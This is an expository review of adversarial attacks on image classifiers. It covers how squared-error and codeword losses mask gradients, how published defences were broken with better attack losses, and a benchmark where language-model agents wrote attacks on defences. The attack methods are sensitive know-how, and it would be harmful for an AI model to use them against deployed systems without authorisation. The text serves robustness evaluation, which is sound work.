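∂L/∂aₖ = 2(oₖ − cₖ)(1 − oₖ²)

The first factor is zero when the output equals its target, and the second approaches zero when the output nears 1 or −1. If the codeword entries are all ±1, a well-trained network makes both factors small at once. Most entries in random codewords such as Saito and Roy's are well between −1 and 1, so the second factor usually stays large.

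Squared error on raw logits has coefficients proportional to zᵢ − yᵢ, which do not saturate. The masking in these examples therefore comes from softmax or tanh, not from squaring the error.

### Logit gaps of 20 and 200

The table gives the exact size of the true class's coefficient when there are two classes and the true class leads by a gap Δ. For tanh, it shows one output entry whose target is 1 and whose value before tanh is Δ/2.

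| Loss | Δ = 1 | Δ = 20 | Δ = 200 | Gap at which single precision gives only zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, softmax | 0.27 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | about 103 |
| Squared error, softmax | 0.21 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | about 52 |
| Squared error, tanh | 0.85 | 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁷³ | about 18 |

Neural networks commonly run in single precision, a 32-bit number format whose smallest positive value is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. At a logit gap of 200, the computer rounds e⁻²⁰⁰ to zero. The true class then has a probability of exactly 1, the other class has exactly 0, and both coefficients in the cross-entropy gradient are zero. PGD moves each pixel by the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point. The measured robust accuracy is therefore close to the clean accuracy.

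A gap of 20 removes only part of the gradient. Single precision can store the wrong class's coefficient of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, but numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the true class's probability rounds to 1 and its coefficient becomes zero. The computed gradient still raises the wrong class's logit but no longer lowers the true class's. With tanh, the same gap removes the whole gradient, because tanh(10) also rounds to 1 and both factors of the gradient become zero.

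A small gradient can hinder attacks that use the gradient's size, but it does not by itself hinder L∞ PGD, which uses only the sign. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code of one published defence included a version of PGD that omitted the sign step. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, this version succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with a logit-difference loss. The cross-entropy gradient can be as large as 1 near a decision boundary and 10⁻⁵ or less on a confident prediction, whereas the logit-difference gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten.

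In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu put the limits for cross-entropy at logit gaps of 16.6 in half precision, 103 in single precision and 744 in double precision. In a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019, most gaps were above the single-precision limit and many were in the thousands. The network's clean accuracy was 81.30%. Under 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, its accuracy fell to 79.12% when the attack loss was cross-entropy and to 40.07% when it was a logit difference.

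Croce and Hein divided the same network's logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 before running PGD on cross-entropy. The attack worked much better than it had without the division, when almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits doesn't change the network's decisions, so any change in measured accuracy must be a measurement error. This makes the division an easy check to run on any new loss.

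Large gaps in accuracy between attacks also appear with defensive distillation, which trains on softened labels, and with networks that pull each class towards a fixed centre. One network of the second kind kept 89.48% accuracy when Croce and Hein's improved PGD used cross-entropy, but 0.00% when it used their own loss.

An attacker can avoid the vanishing cross-entropy gradient by choosing a particular wrong class t and minimising −log pₜ. If the network is certain that the picture shows a cat and the target is dog, the derivative of this loss is 1 for the cat logit and −1 for the dog logit. The attack then lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit at full strength, even when the gap between them is 200. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) derive this behaviour in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* and show that the gradient fades only once the network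 is confident in the target class. Choosing a target doesn't solve the problem for squared error on softmax outputs, because that gradient is zero both when the network is certain of the original class and when it is certain of the target.

### How much does rounding error matter?

Yu and Xu argue that floating-point error weakens attacks even on networks with ordinary gaps. They measured the relative error of the cross-entropy gradient at different gaps and found it smallest at a gap of about 1. It rises for larger gaps, and it also rises as the gap approaches zero, where an attack is about to succeed. Their loss, MIFPE, therefore rescales the logits at every step:

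MIFPE = cross-entropy of (T · z/Δ), with T = 1

Here Δ is the current gap between the top two logits, and the program treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient.

Yu and Xu ran 100-step PGD on 19 CIFAR-10 networks. Compared with plain cross-entropy, the MIFPE loss lowered measured robust accuracy by 39 points on Atzmon and colleagues' network and by 0.9 to 7.6 points on the other 18. Compared with the logit difference, it lowered it by only 0.01 to 2.2 points. On all 19 networks, MIFPE came within 0.6 points of the best known attack, which used at least 4,900 steps. On MNIST, it fell short of the best known attack by up to 3.8 points.

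The gains are real, but rounding error may not be their main cause. Yu and Xu repeated their test on an adversarially trained network in half, single and double precision, and PGD's results barely changed. Rounding error is about 500 million times smaller in double precision than in single, so PGD should have improved a great deal if rounding were the problem.

A more likely explanation is that rescaling changes which classes the attack pushes the image toward. With logits of (20, 10, 0), the cross-entropy coefficient for dog is about 22,000 times that for ship, so ship has almost no effect on the attack. Dividing the logits by the gap of 10 reduces the ratio to 2.7. In another of Yu and Xu's experiments, PGD became stronger as they let more logits contribute to the gradient, which fits this explanation.

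Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced T = 1 with a value computed afresh at each step. While an untargeted attack has not yet succeeded, they choose the t that maximises

(t/Δ) × (1 − p_top)

where p_top is the top class's probability after rescaling. This makes the useful part of the gradient as large as possible relative to a fixed rounding error. With two classes the best t is 1.28, so the earlier choice of 1 was already close.

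The new loss brought a correspondingly small improvement, beating MIFPE by at most 0.19 points on any network and doing slightly worse on both networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. On one CIFAR-10 network, attacking with the new loss left robust accuracy at 47.05%, whereas AutoAttack had reduced it to 39.76%, so a gradient attack can evidently still fail for reasons that a better loss does not fix.

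### When a higher loss does not mean a stronger attack

The squared error to a codeword can grow without bringing the attacker any closer to a wrong class, and the same can happen with one-hot targets. Suppose a network trained with squared error on its logits outputs (2, 1, 0) for the cat picture, whose target is (1, 0, 0). The gradient of the summed squared error with respect to the logits is (2, 2, 0), so an attacker who follows it raises the cat and dog logits equally, and cat keeps its lead of 1.

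If the attack reaches (6, 5, 0), the squared error rises from 2 to 50, but the classifier still predicts cat. An output of (1.4, 1.6, 0) would change the prediction to dog, but its squared error is only 2.72. Extra steps, restarts or higher precision cannot fix this attack, because even a perfect optimiser would produce the first output rather than the second.

Tramèr and colleagues found inconsistent losses of this kind in several published evaluations. One defence scored each class with a separate detector and predicted the class with the highest score. The original attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes, which an attacker can do by raising all the scores together, without changing the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and maximised its lead, which reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

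A successful attack is valid even if its loss is inconsistent. Another defence took a majority vote of three networks, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of their probabilities. They knew this loss was inconsistent, since fooling two of the three networks would have been enough, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. Inconsistency is a problem when an attack fails, because the failure is then not evidence that the classifier is robust.

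### Building the attack from the decision rule

Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen published defences and lowered the accuracy of all of them, although almost all had already faced adaptive attacks. The new attacks were consistently simpler than the original ones. For a classifier with a new loss or target code, their approach leads to the following procedure:

1. Write down the rule by which the trained network picks a class. The training loss and the theory behind it no longer matter at this point. For a coded network, the rule is to choose the codeword nearest to the output f(x).
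2. Turn the rule into one score per class, such as sₖ = −‖f(x) − cₖ‖² for codeword cₖ. If all codewords have the same length, the simpler score f(x)·cₖ gives the same ranking.
3. For each wrong class t, run PGD to maximise sₜ − s_y, where y is the true class. Count the image as broken if any step of any run changes the answer.
4. Repeat from several random starting points, with enough steps for the loss to stop rising.
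5. Run an attack that uses no gradients, and count its successes too.

In the earlier example with four-entry codewords, the output for the cat picture was (0.9, −0.6, 0.2, −0.7). The scores f(x)·cₖ are 2.4 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0.6 for ship, and an attack program can use them as ordinary logits. The gradient of the dog score minus the cat score with respect to the output is (0, 2, −2, 0), which is nonzero only in the two entries where the cat and dog codewords differ.

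These scores make the attack loss consistent, but they do not prevent saturation. If the network ends in tanh, the gradient still contains the factor 1 − oₖ², which can round to zero. The attacker can compute the scores from the values before tanh and then check each candidate on the complete network, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the sigmoid outputs of an error-correcting ensemble. Or the attacker can keep tanh when computing the output but replace its slope with 1 when computing the gradient. This is an example of backward pass differentiable approximation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced for functions with missing or unhelpful gradients.

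### Two losses for the gap between scores

The logit-margin loss adapts Carlini and Wagner's f to untargeted attacks:

margin loss = max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y

The margin loss is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. Its coefficients are 1 for the highest-scoring wrong class and −1 for the true class, however confident the network is.

In the same notation, Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio is

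DLR = (max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ is the largest logit and z₍₃₎ the third largest. If a defender multiplies all the logits by α, the numerator and the denominator both grow by α, and the ratio stays the same for every image. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is therefore also unchanged. Adding a constant to every logit has no effect either, since both parts are differences.

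The margin loss grows with α, but L∞ PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the extra size doesn't affect the attack. Rescaling could mask the gradient only by pushing values outside the range the computer can represent. In Croce and Hein's comparison, attacks using the margin loss left individual networks with up to 21 points more robust accuracy than attacks using DLR, and never more than 5 points less.

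DLR needs at least three classes. The version that aims at a chosen class t needs four. Its numerator is zₜ − z_y, and its denominator is the largest logit minus the average of the third and fourth largest. With the original denominator, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the target ranked third, and its gradient would be zero.

Neither the margin loss nor DLR is always better than cross-entropy for attacking a classifier. On one adversarially trained network in Yu and Xu's comparison, PGD reduced accuracy to 51.56% with cross-entropy, 52.07% with the margin loss and 52.81% with DLR. AutoAttack includes both cross-entropy and DLR in case one of them fails.

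### Restarts, more steps and attacks without gradients

The number of steps and their size can matter as much as the attack loss. One of the thirteen defences trained several networks together and added a loss term that rewarded disagreement between them. Its inventors reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step attack with a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250, and 7% when they ran the attack three times per image. A different gradient attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

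Attacks that don't use gradients are most useful when a defence makes the gradient uninformative by design. Another defence kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the image made the output jump. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 50.0%. When Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained version, the gradient-based attack FAB never succeeded, and accuracy stayed at 79.28%. The gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around the image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

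Square Attack is not sufficient by itself, however. On the fixed-centre network that DLR reduced to zero, it still left 35.82% accuracy.

### Warning signs of a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues list several results that a working attack should not produce:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. An iterative attack has more chances to improve its result, so if FGSM does better than PGD, PGD has probably become stuck.
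- Accuracy stays high as the budget grows. A larger budget allows everything a smaller one does and should raise the success rate markedly. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, enough to turn any image grey, the error-correcting ensemble still appeared to keep nearly 40% accuracy.
- An attack with no budget limit fails on some images. The attacker could simply replace the picture with one from another class, so the success rate should be 100%.
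- Transfer attacks, or attacks that use only the output, beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything that these attackers can, so the gradient must be misleading.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. An adversarial example that turns up by chance should not be hard to find with a useful gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues were also suspicious when the ensemble trained for disagreement appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained network, at 30.4% against 27.8% for a budget of 0.02. Attacks using cross-entropy and the margin loss usually give results within a few points of each other, so a large difference is another clue. One such difference led them to the missing sign step in the PGD program described above.

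Many researchers treated the absence of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs as proof that a defence does not mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, reject that use because the signs do not cover every case. Their objection concerns defences that add random noise to the network, but the same reasoning applies to other defences. Athalye and colleagues had also warned that the list might be incomplete. A failed transfer attack is especially weak evidence of robustness because, as Tramèr and colleagues note, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

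### Can software design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. This is a strong argument against relying on a fixed program such as AutoAttack, but a weaker one against using agents built on language models, which can read a paper, inspect the code and write a new attack for each defence.

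*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on 75 implementations of image defences, 51 from published research code and 24 from a self-study course that had rewritten defences to be easy to analyse. The agent received a description of the defence and its code, and had to produce images that fooled it. One agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the research implementations. The agent that did best on the research implementations succeeded on 21% of them and 54% of the exercises.

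Giving a model a paper describing a successful attack on the defence did not significantly improve its results, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in making an attack work in untidy research code. Carlini and colleagues also point out that attacks that don't use gradients can break many defences, so not every success required a custom attack. In March 2025, agents were already breaking some research defences without a person designing the attack. Language models have become far more capable since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

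## What did the 2018 test of squared error and random codewords show?

Saito and Roy, at SAP Asia in Singapore, trained three versions of the same network and tested them with seven gradient-based attacks. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error and one-hot targets with random codewords raised the measured accuracy under attack by up to 98.7 percentage points. However, an attack they adapted to the new design removed much of the gain. Some results in their tables also contradict each other.

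### Three networks and seven attacks

All three networks were DenseNets, convolutional networks in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers:

- The cross-entropy network had softmax outputs and one-hot targets.
- The softmax squared-error network differed from it only in the loss.
- The codeword network had 128 tanh outputs, and training minimised their squared error to random codewords.

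Saito and Roy used a secret key to draw the codewords before training, but gave them to the white-box attacker. Codewords of 64, 256 or 1,024 entries produced no significant difference in robustness.

The changes lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy, softmax squared-error and codeword networks reached 93.3%, 93.1% and 93.0%. On MNIST they reached 99.6%, 99.7% and 99.6%, and on Fashion-MNIST 94.8%, 94.8% and 94.5%.

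The attacks came from CleverHans, a software library. Four of them had a fixed L∞ budget:

- FGSM took one step.
- BIM took ten steps of 0.05.
- The momentum iterative method (MIM), which adds a running memory of past gradients to BIM, took ten steps of 0.06.
- PGD took 40 steps of 0.01 from a random start.

The other three attacks searched for a small successful change, with no fixed limit on its size. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and L-BFGS, an older targeted attack, each tried five values of the constant c with up to 1,000 iterations per value. DeepFool, which treats the decision boundaries as flat and steps towards the nearest one, ran for 10 to 40 iterations.

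Against the two networks trained on squared error, the attacks that normally rely on cross-entropy used squared error instead.

### Where the headline gains came from

Both of the paper's headline figures come from Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST. Under the untargeted version, the cross-entropy network had 0.8% accuracy and the codeword network had 99.5%, a difference of 98.7 points. The targeted version succeeded on 100% of images against the cross-entropy network and 0.2% against the codeword network, a difference of 99.8 points.

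This attack expects one logit per class, but none of the codeword network's 128 outputs stands for a class. Saito and Roy acknowledge the mismatch, which their tailored version avoids by comparing distances to codewords. For a target class t, it minimises the size of the change plus c times

f = max(D(z, cₜ) − min over i ≠ t of D(z, cᵢ), 0)

where z is the network's output, cₜ and cᵢ are codewords and D is the ordinary straight-line distance.

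The table gives the targeted success rates against the codeword network at c = 1. All three attacks succeeded on every image against the cross-entropy network.

| Dataset | Standard Carlini–Wagner | L-BFGS | Tailored Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.2% | 55.4% | 86.8% |
| MNIST | 0.6% | 72.0% | 77.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 59.2% | 82.6% | 82.9% |

The L-BFGS attack ordinarily minimises the cross-entropy to the target class. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error, which required no new attack design, makes it move the network's output towards the target's codeword. The modified attack fooled the MNIST network on 72% of images, so the network's near-perfect score under the standard Carlini–Wagner attack had little to do with robustness.

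Saito and Roy point out that the codeword network still did better than the cross-entropy network under the tailored attack, by up to 28.5 points. But the attack has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, so a success rate below 100% means that the optimisation failed, and doesn't show how large a change the attacker would have needed. The average size of the successful changes would have been informative, but the paper gives only success rates and sample images. In those samples, Saito and Roy found the changes much less visible than those from PGD and MIM.

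The tailored attack probably had room to improve. Raising c from 0.1 to 1 increased its success on MNIST from 71.5% to 77.2%, and the paper reports no results for a larger c. It is also unclear whether the program measured distances from the logits, as the formula does, or from the values after tanh, which the network uses to classify. If it followed the formula, f could reach zero before the predicted class changed, because the nearest codeword before tanh is not always the nearest one after it. If it used the values after tanh, the flat parts of tanh may have slowed the attack.

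### Attacks that disagree with each other

The attacks with a fixed budget show a similar problem. This table gives each network's accuracy under untargeted white-box attacks with ε = 0.1.

| Dataset and network | FGSM, 1 step | BIM, 10 steps | MIM, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 19.3% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10, softmax squared error | 66.6% | 24.0% | 50.9% | 60.8% |
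| CIFAR-10, codewords | 60.4% | 39.0% | 59.3% | 83.9% |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 65.4% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| MNIST, softmax squared error | 98.5% | 49.0% | 95.6% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, codewords | 91.8% | 42.9% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, cross-entropy | 22.5% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, softmax squared error | 36.2% | 17.6% | 21.1% | 31.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, codewords | 38.9% | 8.9% | 57.4% | 80.2% |

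All three iterative attacks lower the cross-entropy networks' accuracy more than FGSM does, with results within a percentage point of each other. PGD is weaker than a single FGSM step against the codeword networks on every dataset, a standard sign of gradient masking. On Fashion-MNIST, the codeword networks keep 80.2% accuracy under PGD but only 8.9% under BIM.

Apart from the random start, PGD and BIM differ here only in the number and size of their steps. Forty steps of 0.01 can cross the range from −0.1 to 0.1 twice, so PGD could move far enough. A likely explanation is that PGD got stuck at points that BIM could get past with its larger steps.

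The codeword network's accuracy under PGD also changed little as the perturbation budget grew. When ε rose from 0.02 to 0.1, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 83.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.5% to 99.3% on MNIST.

The clearest contradiction is between targeted and untargeted PGD. With ε = 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, targeted PGD moved 83.4% of images to a wrong class chosen in advance. At most 16.6% of images can therefore be robust at this budget, yet the easier, untargeted version left 80.2% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, targeted PGD succeeded on 46.7% of images, which limits robust accuracy to 53.3%, compared with the measured 83.9%. (The random targets must have excluded the true class. Otherwise about a tenth of the targeted attacks would have succeeded with no change to the image, but some success rates are below 1%.)

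The attack loss is a plausible explanation. Untargeted PGD increases the squared error between the output o and the true codeword c. The gradient of this loss with respect to the output is 2(o − c), which is close to zero on a well-classified image, and its direction depends on the small error that remains after training. Targeted PGD reduces the squared error to a wrong codeword, which is typically about 9.2 away from the true one, so its gradient starts out large and leads towards a misclassification.

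An attack can also increase the squared error without affecting the classifier's decision, as in the earlier example with four-entry codewords, and a long code leaves many more directions in which this can happen. The differences between ten codewords span only nine of the 128 independent output directions. Movement along any of the remaining 119 can increase the squared error but has no effect on the decision.

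The attacks without a fixed budget fail in the same way. On Fashion-MNIST, the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack left the codeword network with up to 94.6% accuracy, slightly above its 94.5% clean accuracy, although the targeted version moved more than half of the images to a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool left the codeword network with 58.3% accuracy after 10 iterations and 58.2% after 40. Forty iterations left the softmax squared-error network, whose outputs do correspond to classes, with only 6.1%.

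### How much of the gain remains?

The lowest figure in each row of the table is the best available estimate of robust accuracy. The codeword network's lowest figures all occur under BIM and are 39.0% on CIFAR-10, 42.9% on MNIST and 8.9% on Fashion-MNIST. The cross-entropy network's lowest figures are 4.1%, 0.8% and 2.9%, respectively.

By this measure, the codeword network is more robust than the softmax squared-error network on CIFAR-10 (39.0% versus 24.0%) but less robust on the other two datasets. Both networks have 19.6% accuracy on MNIST under BIM with ε = 0.2.

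Even these figures are probably too high, because BIM used the same unreliable loss as PGD. The codeword network kept 63.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BIM with ε = 0.05, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 45.8% under PGD with a smaller budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). A much better attack on the codeword network probably exists, because otherwise a new loss and random codewords would beat adversarial training by a wide margin, with higher clean accuracy and no attacked images in training. Saito and Roy did not test an attack that used differences between codeword distances under a fixed L∞ budget.

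### Transfer attacks

Saito and Roy also made adversarial examples on the cross-entropy network and tried them on the other two. These are the accuracies under the Carlini–Wagner attack at c = 0.01:

| Dataset and network | Transfer attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax squared error | 48.3% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10, codewords | 61.2% | 58.3% |
| MNIST, softmax squared error | 99.6% | 89.7% |
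| MNIST, codewords | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, softmax squared error | 93.7% | 15.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, codewords | 95.2% | 94.6% |

The white-box attack was never weaker than the transfer attack, which Saito and Roy describe as the expected result. But it lowered the CIFAR-10 codeword network's accuracy by only 3 points more than the transfer attack, which used no information about that network. For the softmax squared-error network, the difference was 40 points. The white-box attack could make little use of the codeword network's weights because it used the wrong loss for codewords.

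The high transfer accuracies are weak evidence of robustness too. The Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool look for the smallest change that fools the source network, so their examples may not fool another network with slightly different decision boundaries. The only transfer test with a fixed budget used MIM with ε = 0.01, and at that setting even the white-box attack left the CIFAR-10 codeword network with 91.9% accuracy. A transfer test at ε = 0.1, where the white-box results contradict each other, would have been more useful.

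### Smaller Lipschitz bounds

Saito and Roy also computed an upper bound on how much each convolutional layer could stretch its input. The bounds were consistently lower in the softmax squared-error network than in the cross-entropy network, by up to a factor of three. They did not report bounds for the codeword network.

It is also weak evidence of how squared error affects robustness, because Saito and Roy did not measure the top logit's lead, which may have shrunk along with the bounds.

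Squared error on softmax outputs should produce a smaller lead. If a two-class network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.01, the gradient with respect to the true class's logit has size 0.01 for cross-entropy but about 0.0004 for squared error. Squared error has therefore almost stopped enlarging the lead when the cross-entropy gradient is still 25 times as large. This would lead to smaller weights whether or not the decision boundary had moved.

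Layer bounds are especially hard to interpret in a DenseNet because the standard design applies batch normalization between convolutions. Batch normalization rescales each channel to a set spread. Dividing a convolution's weights by three divides its bound by three, but the next normalization cancels the change, so the network's predictions stay practically the same. A useful bound would have to include the normalization layers too.

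### What the design cannot separate

The first two networks differ only in their loss, so comparing them isolates the effect of squared error on softmax outputs, though failures of the attacks could distort the comparison. The codeword network differs from the softmax squared-error network in its targets, final activation and number of outputs. Any difference in robustness between these two could come from tanh instead of the codewords, because no network combined tanh with one-hot targets, or codewords with a linear output.

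Codewords of length 64 to 1,024 performed about the same. This is weak evidence that the robustness does not come from correcting errors in individual entries, because if it did, longer codewords should have helped. The result also fits the theory that nearly orthogonal codewords behave much like one-hot targets.

The paper establishes that a DenseNet can learn random codewords with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and that attacks which work on a cross-entropy network can fail badly on a network with another loss or output format. To their credit, Saito and Roy also built the tailored attack, which provides some of the best evidence against their headline figures.

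### Later tests of similar targets

No one appears to have published a direct replication of these three networks or a re-evaluation with stronger attacks. They were not among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2020, most of which proved no more robust than a baseline model.

Kim, Bargal and colleagues (2019) ran the closest independent test in *Multi-way Encoding for Robustness*. They used exactly orthogonal random codewords, trained with squared error and left out tanh, which removes one of the confounding factors. The codewords had 2,000 entries and a magnitude of 1,000. Under a white-box FGSM attack on MNIST with ε = 0.2, codewords raised accuracy from 34.9% to 54.9% on network design A and from 22.5% to 70.5% on design C. These networks were trained only on unaltered images, and a single FGSM step is a weak test of them.

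Kim and colleagues also varied the loss and the code separately, but only under transfer attacks. The attacker built FGSM examples on a network of the other design, trained with one-hot targets and cross-entropy.

| Targets and loss | Accuracy of network C | Accuracy of network A |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot, cross-entropy | 30.1% | 56.8% |
| One-hot, squared error | 42.1% | 55.9% |
| Orthogonal codewords, cross-entropy | 53.7% | 67.4% |
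| Orthogonal codewords, squared error | 94.3% | 92.5% |

Squared error alone made little difference to network A and raised network C's accuracy by 12 points, while combining squared error with codewords had by far the largest effect. But the networks in the last row had 2,000 outputs and the others had 10, so the length of the code could explain part of that effect. Length seems to matter a good deal. With squared error and 10-entry codewords, accuracy under white-box FGSM was 18.1%, compared with 54.9% for 2,000-entry codewords.

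The codeword network also has an advantage in a transfer attack because its gradients differ from those of the attacker's one-hot network. Kim and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.35 between the gradient signs of two one-hot networks of design A, but only 0.02 between those of a one-hot and a codeword network. When the attacker's network used the same codewords as the target, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 87.5% for design C and from 92.5% to 82.9% for design A. The difference in gradients offers no protection against a white-box attacker, who has the target's weights.

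In *Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification* (2021), Chen, Li and colleagues replaced one-hot targets with images such as random matrices and spectrograms of a voice speaking the class name. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these networks kept more accuracy than one-hot networks under FGSM and a five-step iterative attack. Short random vectors gave about as much robustness as large random matrices, which agrees with Saito and Roy's finding on codeword length. The untargeted attacks again increased the distance to the true target, so they could fail for the same reasons as the attacks on random codewords. Training length also confounds the comparison, since the networks with the new targets trained for 600 passes through the data and the one-hot networks for 200.

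Chou and Chen (2025) argue in *Contrastive ECOC* that random and hand-designed codes may be suboptimal because they ignore the data. They instead learn the codewords from the training images, and report greater robustness than two baselines on four datasets.

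## Does training with squared error or another loss help on its own?

When training uses no adversarial images, squared error makes a classifier slightly harder to fool than cross-entropy does, but only at small perturbation budgets. Hu and colleagues found that it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1 to 5 percentage points at a budget of 2/255, and by almost nothing at 4/255. Guided complement entropy and a raised softmax temperature seemed to help much more until researchers tested the networks with a more suitable attack.

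Squared error costs little clean accuracy. Hui and Belkin compared it with cross-entropy on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision, using settings that earlier researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, and squared error did at least as well on 22 of them. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 76.2% with squared error and 76.1% with cross-entropy, but an EfficientNet reached only 74.6%, compared with 77.0%. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and squared error trains slowly when there are so many. Hui and Belkin therefore raised the true class's target from 1 to 30 and gave its error 15 times the weight:

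rescaled squared error = (1/K) × [15 (z_y − 30)² + Σ_{i≠y} zᵢ²]

### Squared error under PGD and AutoAttack

Hu and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using either cross-entropy or squared error with simplex targets. They trained each network five times and averaged the results. They ran PGD for 100 steps.

| Dataset and network | Loss | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
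|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Cross-entropy | 95.15% | 8.81% | 0.65% | 0% | 2.74% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Squared error | 95.04% | 30.53% | 6.64% | 0.86% | 4.10% | < 0.1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Cross-entropy | 93.94% | 1.04% | 0% | 0% | 0.33% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Squared error | 95.02% | 37.47% | 23.16% | 7.88% | 5.37% | < 0.1% | 0% |
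| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 79.82% | 2.31% | < 0.1% | 0% | 0.99% | < 0.1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Squared error | 78.91% | 13.76% | 4.63% | 1.21% | 3.67% | 0.16% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Cross-entropy | 77.89% | 0.83% | < 0.1% | 0% | 0.42% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Squared error | 79.65% | 6.48% | 0.42% | < 0.1% | 2.73% | < 0.1% | 0% |

On the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet at 2/255, accuracy is 36 points higher with squared error under PGD, but only 5 points higher under AutoAttack. On the ResNet-18, the gain shrinks from 22 points to 1.4. The remaining gain is small but probably real, because squared error does better in all four comparisons and the AutoAttack results at this budget have standard deviations of at most 0.6 points. At 4/255, the best network's accuracy is 0.16%.

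Two rows can differ in more than the loss. Hu and colleagues chose the better of two combinations of learning rate and batch size for each network, and they chose different combinations for the two CIFAR-100 Wide ResNets.

They also added random noise to the test images. With a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet reached 88.5% with squared error and 84.8% with cross-entropy, but the two ResNet-18s were nearly equal at 90.1% and 90.0%.

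### Why the two attacks disagree

An attacker who maximises squared error may push the output further in the direction of the correct class. For example, if the output for a cat image is twice the simplex target for cat, its squared error is 1, but the formula that turns outputs into class probabilities gives cat a "probability" of 1.9. Hu and colleagues suggest that this may help defend against attacks, but it can only stop an attacker who uses the training loss.

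They tried two better attack losses. Their angle attack turns the output away from the direction of the true class's target. Its gradient is zero when the output points exactly along the target, so it can start slowly on a well-classified image. The other loss was stronger in most cases and produced the PGD figures for squared error in the table. It treats the recovered class probabilities p̂ as logits and applies softmax and cross-entropy to them:

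attack loss = −log softmax(p̂)_y

Most of these values lie between 0 and 1, so softmax doesn't saturate, but it barely distinguishes a wrong class that is close to winning from one that is far behind. Suppose an attack on a CIFAR-10 network has lowered the value for cat to 0.40 and raised the value for dog to 0.35, while the other eight classes share the remaining 0.25 equally. A small further increase for dog would change the prediction, yet 85% of the gradient's upward push goes to the other eight classes.

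AutoAttack avoids this problem because, in its standard version, its DLR and FAB attacks each target one wrong class at a time, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes. This probably explains much of the gap, although Hu and colleagues report only the combined result of AutoAttack's four attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the network trained with cross-entropy classifies about a third as many images correctly under AutoAttack as under PGD, while the network trained with squared error classifies only about a seventh as many. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger PGD attack on their squared-error networks may be possible.

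### Squared error with adversarial training

The gain is more useful when the network trains on attacked images, because it then holds at the full budget of 8/255. Hu and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

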